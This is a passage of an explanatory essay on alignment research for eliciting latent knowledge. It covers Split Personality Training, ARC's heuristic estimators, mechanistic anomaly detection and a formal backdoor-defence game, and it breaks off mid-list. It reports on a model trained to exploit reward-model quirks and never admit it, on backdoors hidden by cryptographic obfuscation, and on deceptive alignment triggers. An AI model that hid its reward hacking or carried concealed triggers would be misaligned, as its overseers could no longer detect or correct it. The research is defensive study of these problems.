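In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) have the model report on itself. They add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and train it to act as an honest reviewer. The adapter is off while the model answers a user, so training the reviewer can't change the model's normal behaviour. They then turn the adapter on, and the model reviews its answer and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

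The reviewer's training data must draw on information that readers of the answers don't have. Otherwise, as Dietz and colleagues point out, the reviewer could learn to simulate an outside reader. They had another AI write two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one encouraging a fault, such as flattering the user. That AI then wrote the reviews used as training examples, using information about which instructions had produced each answer.

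They tested the method on a public copy of a model that Anthropic had designed to be hard to audit. This model exploits a series of invented quirks in the system that supposedly scores its answers, for instance by mentioning the populations of countries for no reason, and its training taught it never to admit this. Here is how often three reviewers were right about its answers:

| Reviewer | Answers that exploit a quirk | Clean answers |
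|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary copy of the base model, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest reviewer | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The outside copy's score shows that nearly half of the bad answers look suspicious to any reader. The reviewer must have used something else for the rest. Its written reviews often named the quirk the model had exploited, although its training data contained no quirks. A version trained without examples of reward hacking or related faults did equally well overall.

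This is good evidence that a model can report knowledge it has learned to conceal, but weaker evidence that the reviewer detects what the model was computing as it wrote a particular answer. The most accurate version processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changes the activations slightly. When the reviewer had to work from the original activations, its overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. Even in an empty conversation, with no answer to review, the reviewer could often list the model's quirks. Much of what it reports must therefore be general knowledge stored in the model's parameters, whereas the owner of the SmartVault needs to know about one particular plan.

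The method also failed on one kind of fault, invented statistics, which the reviewer was very bad at detecting unless Dietz and colleagues trained it specifically to do so. They suggest that a model knows when it is flattering a user but may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, the model has no usable knowledge of the fault for the reviewer to report, and more honesty wouldn't produce it.

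## Heuristic arguments: estimates short of proof

At the end of 2021, ARC wanted to penalise a reporter for the reasons behind its answers, but it had no definition of a reason. Christiano, Neyman and Xu began to work towards one in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). When ARC announced the paper, it described the problem as open and "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

In the SmartVault example, the model predicts the same footage whether the diamond is safe or a theft has been hidden, so only an explanation of how the model reached that prediction can distinguish the two cases.

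Researchers already had two ways to produce such accounts. Interpretability research looks for descriptions that people can understand, but a network may not work in a way that has one. Formal verification proves facts about a network in a form that a computer can check. However, a proof has to rule out every exception, and Christiano and colleagues saw no reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. They proposed a third option, the heuristic argument. A computer could process it like a proof, but it would support only a best guess, which later arguments could overturn.

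### Counting twin primes

Mathematicians have long made guesses of this kind. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one billion, that is about one in 20.7. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about one x in 429 (20.7²). A million consecutive numbers near one billion would then contain about 2,330 pairs.

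This estimate uses the presumption of independence, which means multiplying the probabilities of two events if nothing is known about how they are related. Anyone who notices a relation can then correct the result. The most important relation here is that a prime x is odd (unless it is 2), so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A prime larger than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. The chance that x + 2 avoids the factor 3 therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning gives factors of 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and so on. Together the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, which gives roughly 3,070 pairs.

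The method can also go badly wrong. Applied to x and x + 1, the first calculation predicts just as many prime pairs, and infinitely many in total. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the calculation assigned a probability of 1 to a false claim. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance, which the estimate includes, from the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation, which it leaves out.

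Fermat's last theorem shows how a heuristic argument can succeed in some cases and fail in others. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A simple heuristic argument gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5, and these chances fall further as people check small cases. But for n = 3, it predicts that a solution almost certainly exists. The argument leaves out a formula that turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one. Every large solution has to come from a smaller one through this formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

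In another case, the heuristic was more accurate than Euler. He conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions, whereas the heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example that a more recent proof supports. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the aim is to estimate the average. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the average should be close to zero. When ARC published the example, the independence assumption was unproven, though the essay noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of that hypothesis, found with the help of AI in November 2026, confirms that the total grows hardly faster than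 it would for random signs, which is what the estimate needs.

Arguments of this kind are common in number theory. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they were judging their own arguments.

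### A program that weighs arguments

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity X and a set of arguments π, and return a best guess, G(X | π). It wouldn't have to find the arguments itself. Given no arguments, it would return a default guess.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes it to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After a proof for each of the twenty digits, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

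The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** For any numbers a and b, G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π).
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that X is at least zero can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments π contains.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument that has no bearing on X changes nothing.
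- **Order and repetition.** Rearranging or repeating arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

The fourth and sixth remain informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason" precisely.

The list doesn't require every argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has increased the error from 1 to 2.

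Someone who wants to mislead can distort an estimate far more. In a sum of 100 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, computing only the positive terms pushes the estimate to 50, although the true sum is 0. Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest −1, the true average is zero, but each argument for a high total moves the estimate twice as far as each argument for a low one, so the estimate keeps rising until one side runs out of terms.

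The definition also allows an estimator that runs a program on random inputs and averages the results. Christiano and colleagues wanted to exclude this because the average would be the same if someone scrambled the program's code without changing its outputs, so it can't show why the program behaves as it does. They wanted an estimator that deduces its answer from the program's structure, but they couldn't state the distinction formally. A ban on randomness wouldn't capture it, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs would work just as well.

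### A circuit that uses one input twice

The paper studies these ideas on circuits, which are sequences of simple operations. For example, one circuit takes two independent inputs, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes s = z₁ + z₂ and t = 1 + z₂, then multiplies them. The problem is to find its average output.

Mean propagation goes through the circuit one operation at a time and keeps only the average of each result. For a sum it adds the averages, which is always correct. For a product it multiplies them, which is correct only if the two factors are uncorrelated. Here they aren't, because both contain z₂. Multiplying out the brackets gives

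(z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂²

The first three terms average zero, but z₂² averages 1, so the correct answer is 1. Mean propagation gives 0 × 1 = 0.

Covariance propagation also tracks how the results vary together. The covariance of s and t is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the average of st is E[s]E[t] + Cov(s, t). The covariance of z₂ with itself is its variance, 1. Adding a constant doesn't change the covariance, so Cov(t, z₂) = 1. Adding z₁, which is unrelated to t, doesn't change it either, so Cov(s, t) = 1.

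| Step | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 1 + z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s × t | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

A circuit with a million operations has about 500 billion pairs of results, so tracking every covariance would be slow. Instead, the argument π can list the pairs that matter, and the estimator treats all other covariances as zero. An explanation in this sense is a list of relations that the default guess leaves out, and it doesn't have to be human-readable.

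### How the candidates fail

Covariance propagation can be wrong when a circuit multiplies the result of an earlier multiplication. The estimate then depends on how three quantities vary together, which the method approximates by assuming that they follow a joint normal distribution. For example, the average of z₂⁴ is 3. Covariance propagation correctly gives 3 if a circuit squares z₂ and then squares the result, but it gives 1 if the circuit starts with z₂ and multiplies by z₂ three times in a row. The two circuits provably compute the same thing, so an estimator that respected proofs could be made to give them the same value.

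ARC's extension to relations among three or more quantities, cumulant propagation, reduces such errors but can still produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and π lists covariances of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. The estimator sets the missing covariance of X and Z to zero and calculates

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. In this case, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the answer to 0.42. For relations among more quantities, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in computation. Replacing each negative answer with zero would throw away information and break linearity.

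Other candidates fail in other ways. One rule takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more, it gives ½ for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the products themselves always add up to 1. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), examines an algorithm that searches for estimates satisfying the constraints of linearity and respect for proofs. It succeeds for circuits with yes-or-no outputs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

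### Errors that nobody could have predicted

These failures suggested that the list was incomplete, since an estimator could satisfy linearity and respect for proofs and still be unreasonable. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for a further property based on the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

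Probability theory has a law of this kind, the law of iterated expectations. Someone who expects to revise a forecast upwards tomorrow should revise it today. The corresponding property for estimators, iterated estimation, is

G(G(X | Π) | Π′) = G(X | Π′)

where Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π. In the example with the digits, the estimate is 90.5 after the first proof. Asked at that point what the estimate will be after the second proof, the estimator should answer 90.5. The second proof actually lowers it to 90, but nothing in the first proof gives any hint of that.

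This property concerns an estimator's estimates of its own output, so a programmer could satisfy it with a special rule for questions of that form, without improving the estimator's other answers. The property also gives little guidance on what estimates the estimator should give in simple cases.

The 2024 paper therefore tried a more concrete condition called accuracy. Take a large collection of similar problems and some easily computed clue X about each one. An estimator f is accurate with respect to X if

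E[(Y − f)X] = 0

where Y is the true answer and the average runs over the whole collection. In plain words, nobody can reduce the average squared error by adding a multiple of the clue to the estimate. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and average zero, and let f be 3c₂. This estimate is right on average, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because adding 2c₁ would make it exact.

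Accuracy was hard to achieve even in simple problems, such as estimating the average product of several related normal variables. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables can be paired in more than 650 million ways. An argument can compute part of this sum. Combining two such arguments accurately by weighting and adding them requires counting the pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that this is, in general, at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Approximate counting works in some cases, but can take far too long when two arguments overlap almost completely.

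The other problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The researchers combined three rough estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the overall total, in the way that accuracy requires. The result can be negative even if no entry is, as with a 3 × 3 table with one 1 and eight zeros, whose permanent is 0. They found a more natural combination that avoids negative answers, but it isn't accurate.

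The condition also depends on which problems are in the collection, and that choice seemed arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy couldn't replace iterated estimation. They still thought a good estimator should satisfy some version of the principle, but they didn't have a version they were happy with.

### Measuring how much an explanation explains

Even with a good estimator, ARC would need to tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose a circuit with ten yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 for all 1,024 input combinations. Checking every combination proves this but doesn't explain it. It replaces one surprising fact with 1,024 smaller ones, since each combination gives 1 for no apparent reason.

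The 2022 paper suggests a score that reflects this, an approach that ARC later called surprise accounting. It adds the length of the explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known:

total surprise = |π| + log₂(1 / G(φ | π))

Here φ is the fact to be explained, G(φ | π) is the probability that the estimator gives it, and |π| is the length of the explanation in bits. The lower the total, the better the explanation. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the probability of 1,024 ones is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ and the surprise is 1,024 bits. The table compares this with three possible explanations, using made-up but plausible lengths for the last two:

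| Explanation | Length (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A check of every combination | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| "The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1" | 15 | 512 | 527 |
| "The last step computes 'w or not w'" | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The exhaustive check gains nothing. The explanation in the third row covers only half of the cases, while the one in the last row covers all of them with little work.

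Length is a crude measure of how surprising an explanation is, because a long calculation may be routine. Christiano and colleagues expected a better formula to replace it, and in 2024 ARC still described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details. Surprise accounting also doesn't prevent a misleading selection of arguments from skewing the estimate. It would mainly help in searching for explanations, by favouring short ones that account for a lot. ARC needs to find such explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, its plan to flag cases in which a model's usual behaviour arises for an unusual reason.

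### Does every coincidence have a reason?

All this assumes that an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2023 that whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Neyman's thesis adapts this no-coincidence principle to circuits: if a circuit behaves in a surprising way, a short deductive argument explains why. ARC needs something like this principle because its methods are supposed to work even in the worst case, and they would fail on a behaviour that had no explanation.

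The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. The heuristic explanation, which came much later, assumes that primes and their powers, counted together, should leave the two remainders equally often. The squares of odd primes always leave a remainder of 1, so the primes must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities of this kind now have an adequate heuristic explanation, even where proofs are missing. They also predict that a thorough investigation of a new regularity would usually find an explanation within months or years.

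That is suggestive, but the claim is hard to test without a definition of "explanation". Whenever an estimate fails, defenders of the claim can say that nobody has yet found the right argument. In 2025 Neyman published a version precise enough that it could be disproved, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, describe it as follows.

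A reversible circuit maps each string of 3n bits to a string of 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. Some of these circuits have the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. About 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰, so it would be an outrageous coincidence for a random circuit to have this property.

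The conjecture is that there is a fast program V that takes a circuit and an explanation as input. For every circuit with the property, some explanation makes V accept, but for at least 99% of random circuits, none does. V may therefore accept up to 1% of random circuits, far more than have the property. It only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a relevant way, which may be possible even if the property itself has no short proof.

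To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast program fails one of the two conditions, which would be very difficult. If every true claim of the form "no input does this" had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, V could check the proof, and the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore show that some of these claims have no such proof, which would also settle P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

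According to Dunbar and Aaronson, if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and probably exist inside AI models. Neither result would automatically apply to trained networks, which are very different from random reversible circuits.

They began to address neural networks by asking when a random, untrained network behaves like a random function, meaning that its outputs for different inputs are almost independent. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the fixed rule that each neuron applies to its total input. If the weights have a suitable scale and the network is deep and very wide, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal input. The proof tracks the correlation between two inputs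 from layer to layer, much as covariance propagation does.

ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet the condition. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes its average zero, and the correlation between different inputs then shrinks towards zero with depth, while tanh needs no adjustment.

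Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a new setting for the conjecture, with a different rare property, which is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. They haven't tested the conjecture there. Their result also relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth.

### What might have no explanation

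Some facts are accidents. Suppose a function of 100 bits depends only on the first ten, and happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which introduces the matching sampling principle, doesn't require an explanation of the 49%. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter, and the estimator should then use its computing time to go through their combinations. Leaving accidents unexplained makes the no-coincidence principle more plausible, because the principle then has to cover only facts that are too unlikely to be accidents.

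Other regularities are harder to dismiss as accidents but may still have no short explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. This value follows from the rules, but only through the outcomes of an enormous number of possible games. A chess-playing network may contain a weight that training adjusted until it matched this value. Language models may contain many such weights, because their training data come from the world rather than from a formula. ARC wants its theory to handle these cases but doesn't yet know how.

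Mathematics may also contain a counterexample. The usual axioms of set theory allow infinitely many proofs. If each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would, so the default estimate is that the axioms are inconsistent, though mathematicians generally believe they are consistent. Christiano and colleagues suggest some arguments that might overturn this estimate, but say that nobody can judge them without a much clearer idea of how an estimator would work.

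Even an explanation that exists may be impossible to find. If someone scrambled a network's weights as thoroughly as cryptographers think possible, no analysis of the finished network could recover its structure. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms. But according to the account that describes this plan, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate. The same account says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

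## Detecting good results produced for the wrong reason

ARC wanted formal explanations because they might expose a hidden theft without anyone having to translate the predictor's concepts. Christiano described how this could work in ARC's November 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would explain why a model normally produces a good result, then check whether each new good result has the same cause. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, took up about a third of ARC's research at the time.

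### Why the camera shows a diamond

Applied to the SmartVault, the method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted scenes in which a diamond appears on camera and really is in the room.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor so often predicts a diamond on camera in these scenes.
3. When the predictor expects a new plan to lead to the same picture, check whether π accounts for it. If not, reject the plan.

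π has to explain why millions of pixels form a diamond, why several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and why it looks like the same diamond from one moment to the next. The explanation has to refer to the predictor's weights and inputs. Pointing out that training made the predictor match reality isn't enough, because that is equally true when it correctly predicts faked footage.

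If the predictor simulates physics, for example, π might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The atoms change, so π no longer applies, and the picture stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that looks like it. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. Normally the atoms stay in place because nothing disturbs them much, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

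People supply only the trusted scenes and a test of whether the picture looks right. A program does the rest, so nobody has to find the predictor's concept of a diamond, and π can be about atoms or something no person would recognise. The method therefore avoids ontology mismatch, and it doesn't involve working out what a human would believe. But it tests only whether the picture has its usual cause, while ARC's reporter was supposed to answer any question people could ask.

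ARC suggested testing the idea on a small scale in the Game of Life. Two sensors stand diagonally across from each other on a grid. Whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first in the trusted examples, a single glider has travelled between them. The detector should flag cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

### Rare causes and new ones

A complete explanation would cover too much. Even if nobody tampers with the camera in the trusted scenes, the predictor may give tampering a small probability. The best explanation of its predictions would then include tampering, so faked pictures would count as explained.

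ARC therefore lets the detector leave out rare causes. Developers choose a number ε that is larger than the probability of tampering in the trusted scenes. Suppose the picture has several separate causes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The detector may use any set S of causes for which

Σ pₖ (causes in S) ≥ (1 − ε) Σ pₖ (all causes)

It rejects a plan if any such set fails to explain the new picture. With ε at 0.1%, the remaining causes have to account for at least 99.9% of the trusted pictures:

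| Cause | Share of trusted pictures | Share explained without it | New picture with only this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 90% | 10% | Accepted |
| The vault stops a thief | 9.99% | 90.01% | Accepted |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Rejected |

This rule also rejects harmless causes if they are rare enough. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the picture stable and ε is one in a billion, the detector can leave out any one of them. Christiano thought such errors would be manageable because developers could choose a smaller ε or ask for plans with a more normal mix of causes.

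He was more worried about good plans that are new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted scenes, a clever defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the detector may reject both. He proposed using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas after a theft they do so only because the thief faked them.

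The revised detector has to explain each reading separately, but it may leave out what connects them. After a successful defence, it can't leave out the connection, because a safe diamond also connects the two readings in the trusted scenes. After tampering, it can explain each faked reading without mentioning that the same thief is behind both. That leaves the agreement between the readings unexplained, so the detector rejects the plan. Christiano thought this could work with simple explanations such as those in cumulant propagation, but ARC postponed the idea until it knew more about how explanations would work.

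### Safe distillation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes an easier version of the problem called safe distillation. It starts with a trusted model T that gives the right answers but is very slow. Developers train a faster model, U, to give the same answers, but U might deliberately answer differently after training. A detector has to flag any input x for which U(x) ≠ T(x), in about the time it takes to run U. That is too little time to run T, so T serves only as a formal specification of the right answer.

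ARC often works on this version because it makes clear what counts as an anomaly. A solution seems possible in principle. U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so information about T's answer should be somewhere inside U. Matolcsi understood the rough plan as finding parts of U that do the same job as parts of T, and doubted that this would work. In chess, T might search every possible continuation of the game while U is a neural network that plays well by other means. The two could often choose the same move without sharing any intermediate steps.

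Safe distillation assumes that someone has already specified what it means for the diamond to be safe, even if checking whether it is safe takes too long. The SmartVault's owner also has no such specification T.

### A game about backdoors

ARC has proved results about a related problem. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which a defender sees a single input and has to decide whether it is a trigger:

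1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, which outputs 0 or 1, from an agreed class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution gives the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function, f*, from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

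The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, the attacker could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, and the defender could only guess which it was.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win almost every time as long as ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on random samples of the given function's outputs and takes a majority vote of their predictions on the suspicious input. The samples rarely include inputs on which f and f* differ, so the new models mostly predict f's output. If the majority prediction differs from the given function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

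Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof then uses about 200,000 samples for each new model. These samples have at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, and voting makes up for that. Otherwise, each model is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games.

In general this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn quickly. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, reverses its output on the trigger, and scrambles the code to hide the change. A fast defender without the key can then do little better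 than guess, though one with the key could find the change easily. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests that watching a model's training might help a defender in the same way as the key.

The paper's third result comes closest to mechanistic anomaly detection. A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions about an input, with an answer at the end of each path. One random input in 2ᵏ follows a given path of k questions. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 paths and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. Two trees can differ this rarely only if the trigger's paths through them contain at least 60 questions in total. In the original tree, the chance that a random trigger follows a path of 30 or more questions is less than one in a million, so its path through the altered tree almost always has more than 30 questions. The defender only has to count the questions and raise the alarm at 30.

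This defence looks only at how the tree reached its answer, so it doesn't run the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and they had few other examples. An obvious way to extend the idea to logical formulas is to check whether any step receives an unusual combination of inputs, but this check can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on exactly one input, although each of its steps receives every combination at least one time in eight. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula.

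The game is meant as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where the trigger would be a sign that training is over. The defence by voting is the most general positive result, but it relies on the game's least realistic assumption, that the trigger is random. ARC doubts that this defence would carry over to deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning, and because whatever made the first model deceptive could do the same to the new ones.

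### Simple detectors on language models

EleutherAI, a research group, has tried anomaly detection on the "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. Mallen and colleagues' detectors had done well on such models, but could have succeeded just by detecting the names. EleutherAI made that harder by using many names for each character and testing the detectors on new names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

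A typical detector learns the average μ of the model's activations on Alice's easy questions and a matrix Σ that describes how they normally vary. It then measures how far the activations z on a hard question are from that average:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A large distance counts as a sign of Bob. The researchers tried many other detectors as well. These are the average AUROCs over all of them on four tasks:

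| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Judging the population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic. On the population questions, the best detector for Llama scored only 0.58, even though Llama answered differently for Alice and Bob. Access to the unlabelled test questions raised the best average from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama.

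Success depended mostly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. EleutherAI concluded that these methods might not reliably detect unusual behaviour in a model, even when it matters in practice, and gave the work a lower priority.

These detectors measure whether the model's activations are unusual, without using an explanation of its answers. But activations can be unusual on a harmless question, or ordinary when a bad mechanism produced the answer. The results are therefore evidence against a simpler substitute for ARC's method and provide little evidence about the method itself. Some detectors came a little closer to that method by estimating how much the answer would change if researchers replaced parts of the computation. Johnston and colleagues report that these detectors did worse overall, but sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others failed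 completely.

### What can stay unexplained

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of its plan, and he published his objections in 2025. He thought the full plan had practically no chance of success, while he understood that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. Christiano replied in the comments in 2026, after returning to ARC.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, such as an election, that no analysis of its weights can explain. ARC would have to accept such facts as given. But then it might also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. An explanation that took the model's honesty as given would not help detect deception.

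In his 2024 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Jacob Hilton proposed that ARC concentrate on behaviour that could be catastrophic, but Matolcsi knew of no workable way to do this. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. A search that rewards good explanations might then run out of computing time trying to rediscover gravity before it reached the parts of the model that matter for deception.

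Christiano answered that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, and allows brute facts only about the data. It once expected to take the value of a chess queen as given, but now wants to calculate how much losing the queen reduces a particular model's chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing a set of games. "Obama follows Barack" can remain a brute fact because it is a simple regularity in the data. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method designed to use simple facts should instead derive the good behaviour from many smaller ones.

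He also thought ARC no longer had to choose which behaviours to explain, because the explanation would cover all the structure that training had put into the model. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that works for typical questions. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of explanation. The explanation would omit unimportant details, and the estimator would work them out by using more computing time on the question.

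Christiano admitted that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn, and he proposed learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. But the new version is easier to refute, because if ARC fails to explain a network in a purely computational setting, it can't blame the failure on facts about the world. His reply clarifies the goal, but he described explaining such networks as something ARC still had to achieve.

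Another objection concerns agents that delegate. People explain full shelves in a shop by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. An explanation of the vault's success may also need to appeal to an agent's competence and goals. But "the vault's AI wants the cameras to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants" is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage. Even if ARC could explain that AI in more detail, the problem would return when the AI built another AI or hired people.

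Christiano agreed that if an AI builds another one, neither the developers nor the first AI can be sure that the new one is aligned. ARC doesn't promise to align every later system, but it would give AIs that do research the same techniques it offers human researchers. This limit is reasonable when the first AI doesn't know what its successor will do. It is less satisfying when the vault's AI hires someone to tamper with the camera, because the AI then knows what will happen.

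### False alarms

In his criticism of anomaly detection, Matolcsi imagined a thief who attacks with a swarm of nanobots. The vault's AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. If the trusted scenes contained no nanobots, he saw no reason a detector would accept this defence and still reject tampering. He expected false alarms even when a thief brought an unfamiliar drill. Others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause a false alarm, but they couldn't settle the question without an algorithm.

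ARC's newer idea for telling the two apart is that half-finished tampering looks inconsistent. If the AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If it carries out only half of a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. A detector could therefore use the predictor to work out what would happen if the vault skipped some of its actions.

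Matolcsi liked the idea but saw several problems:

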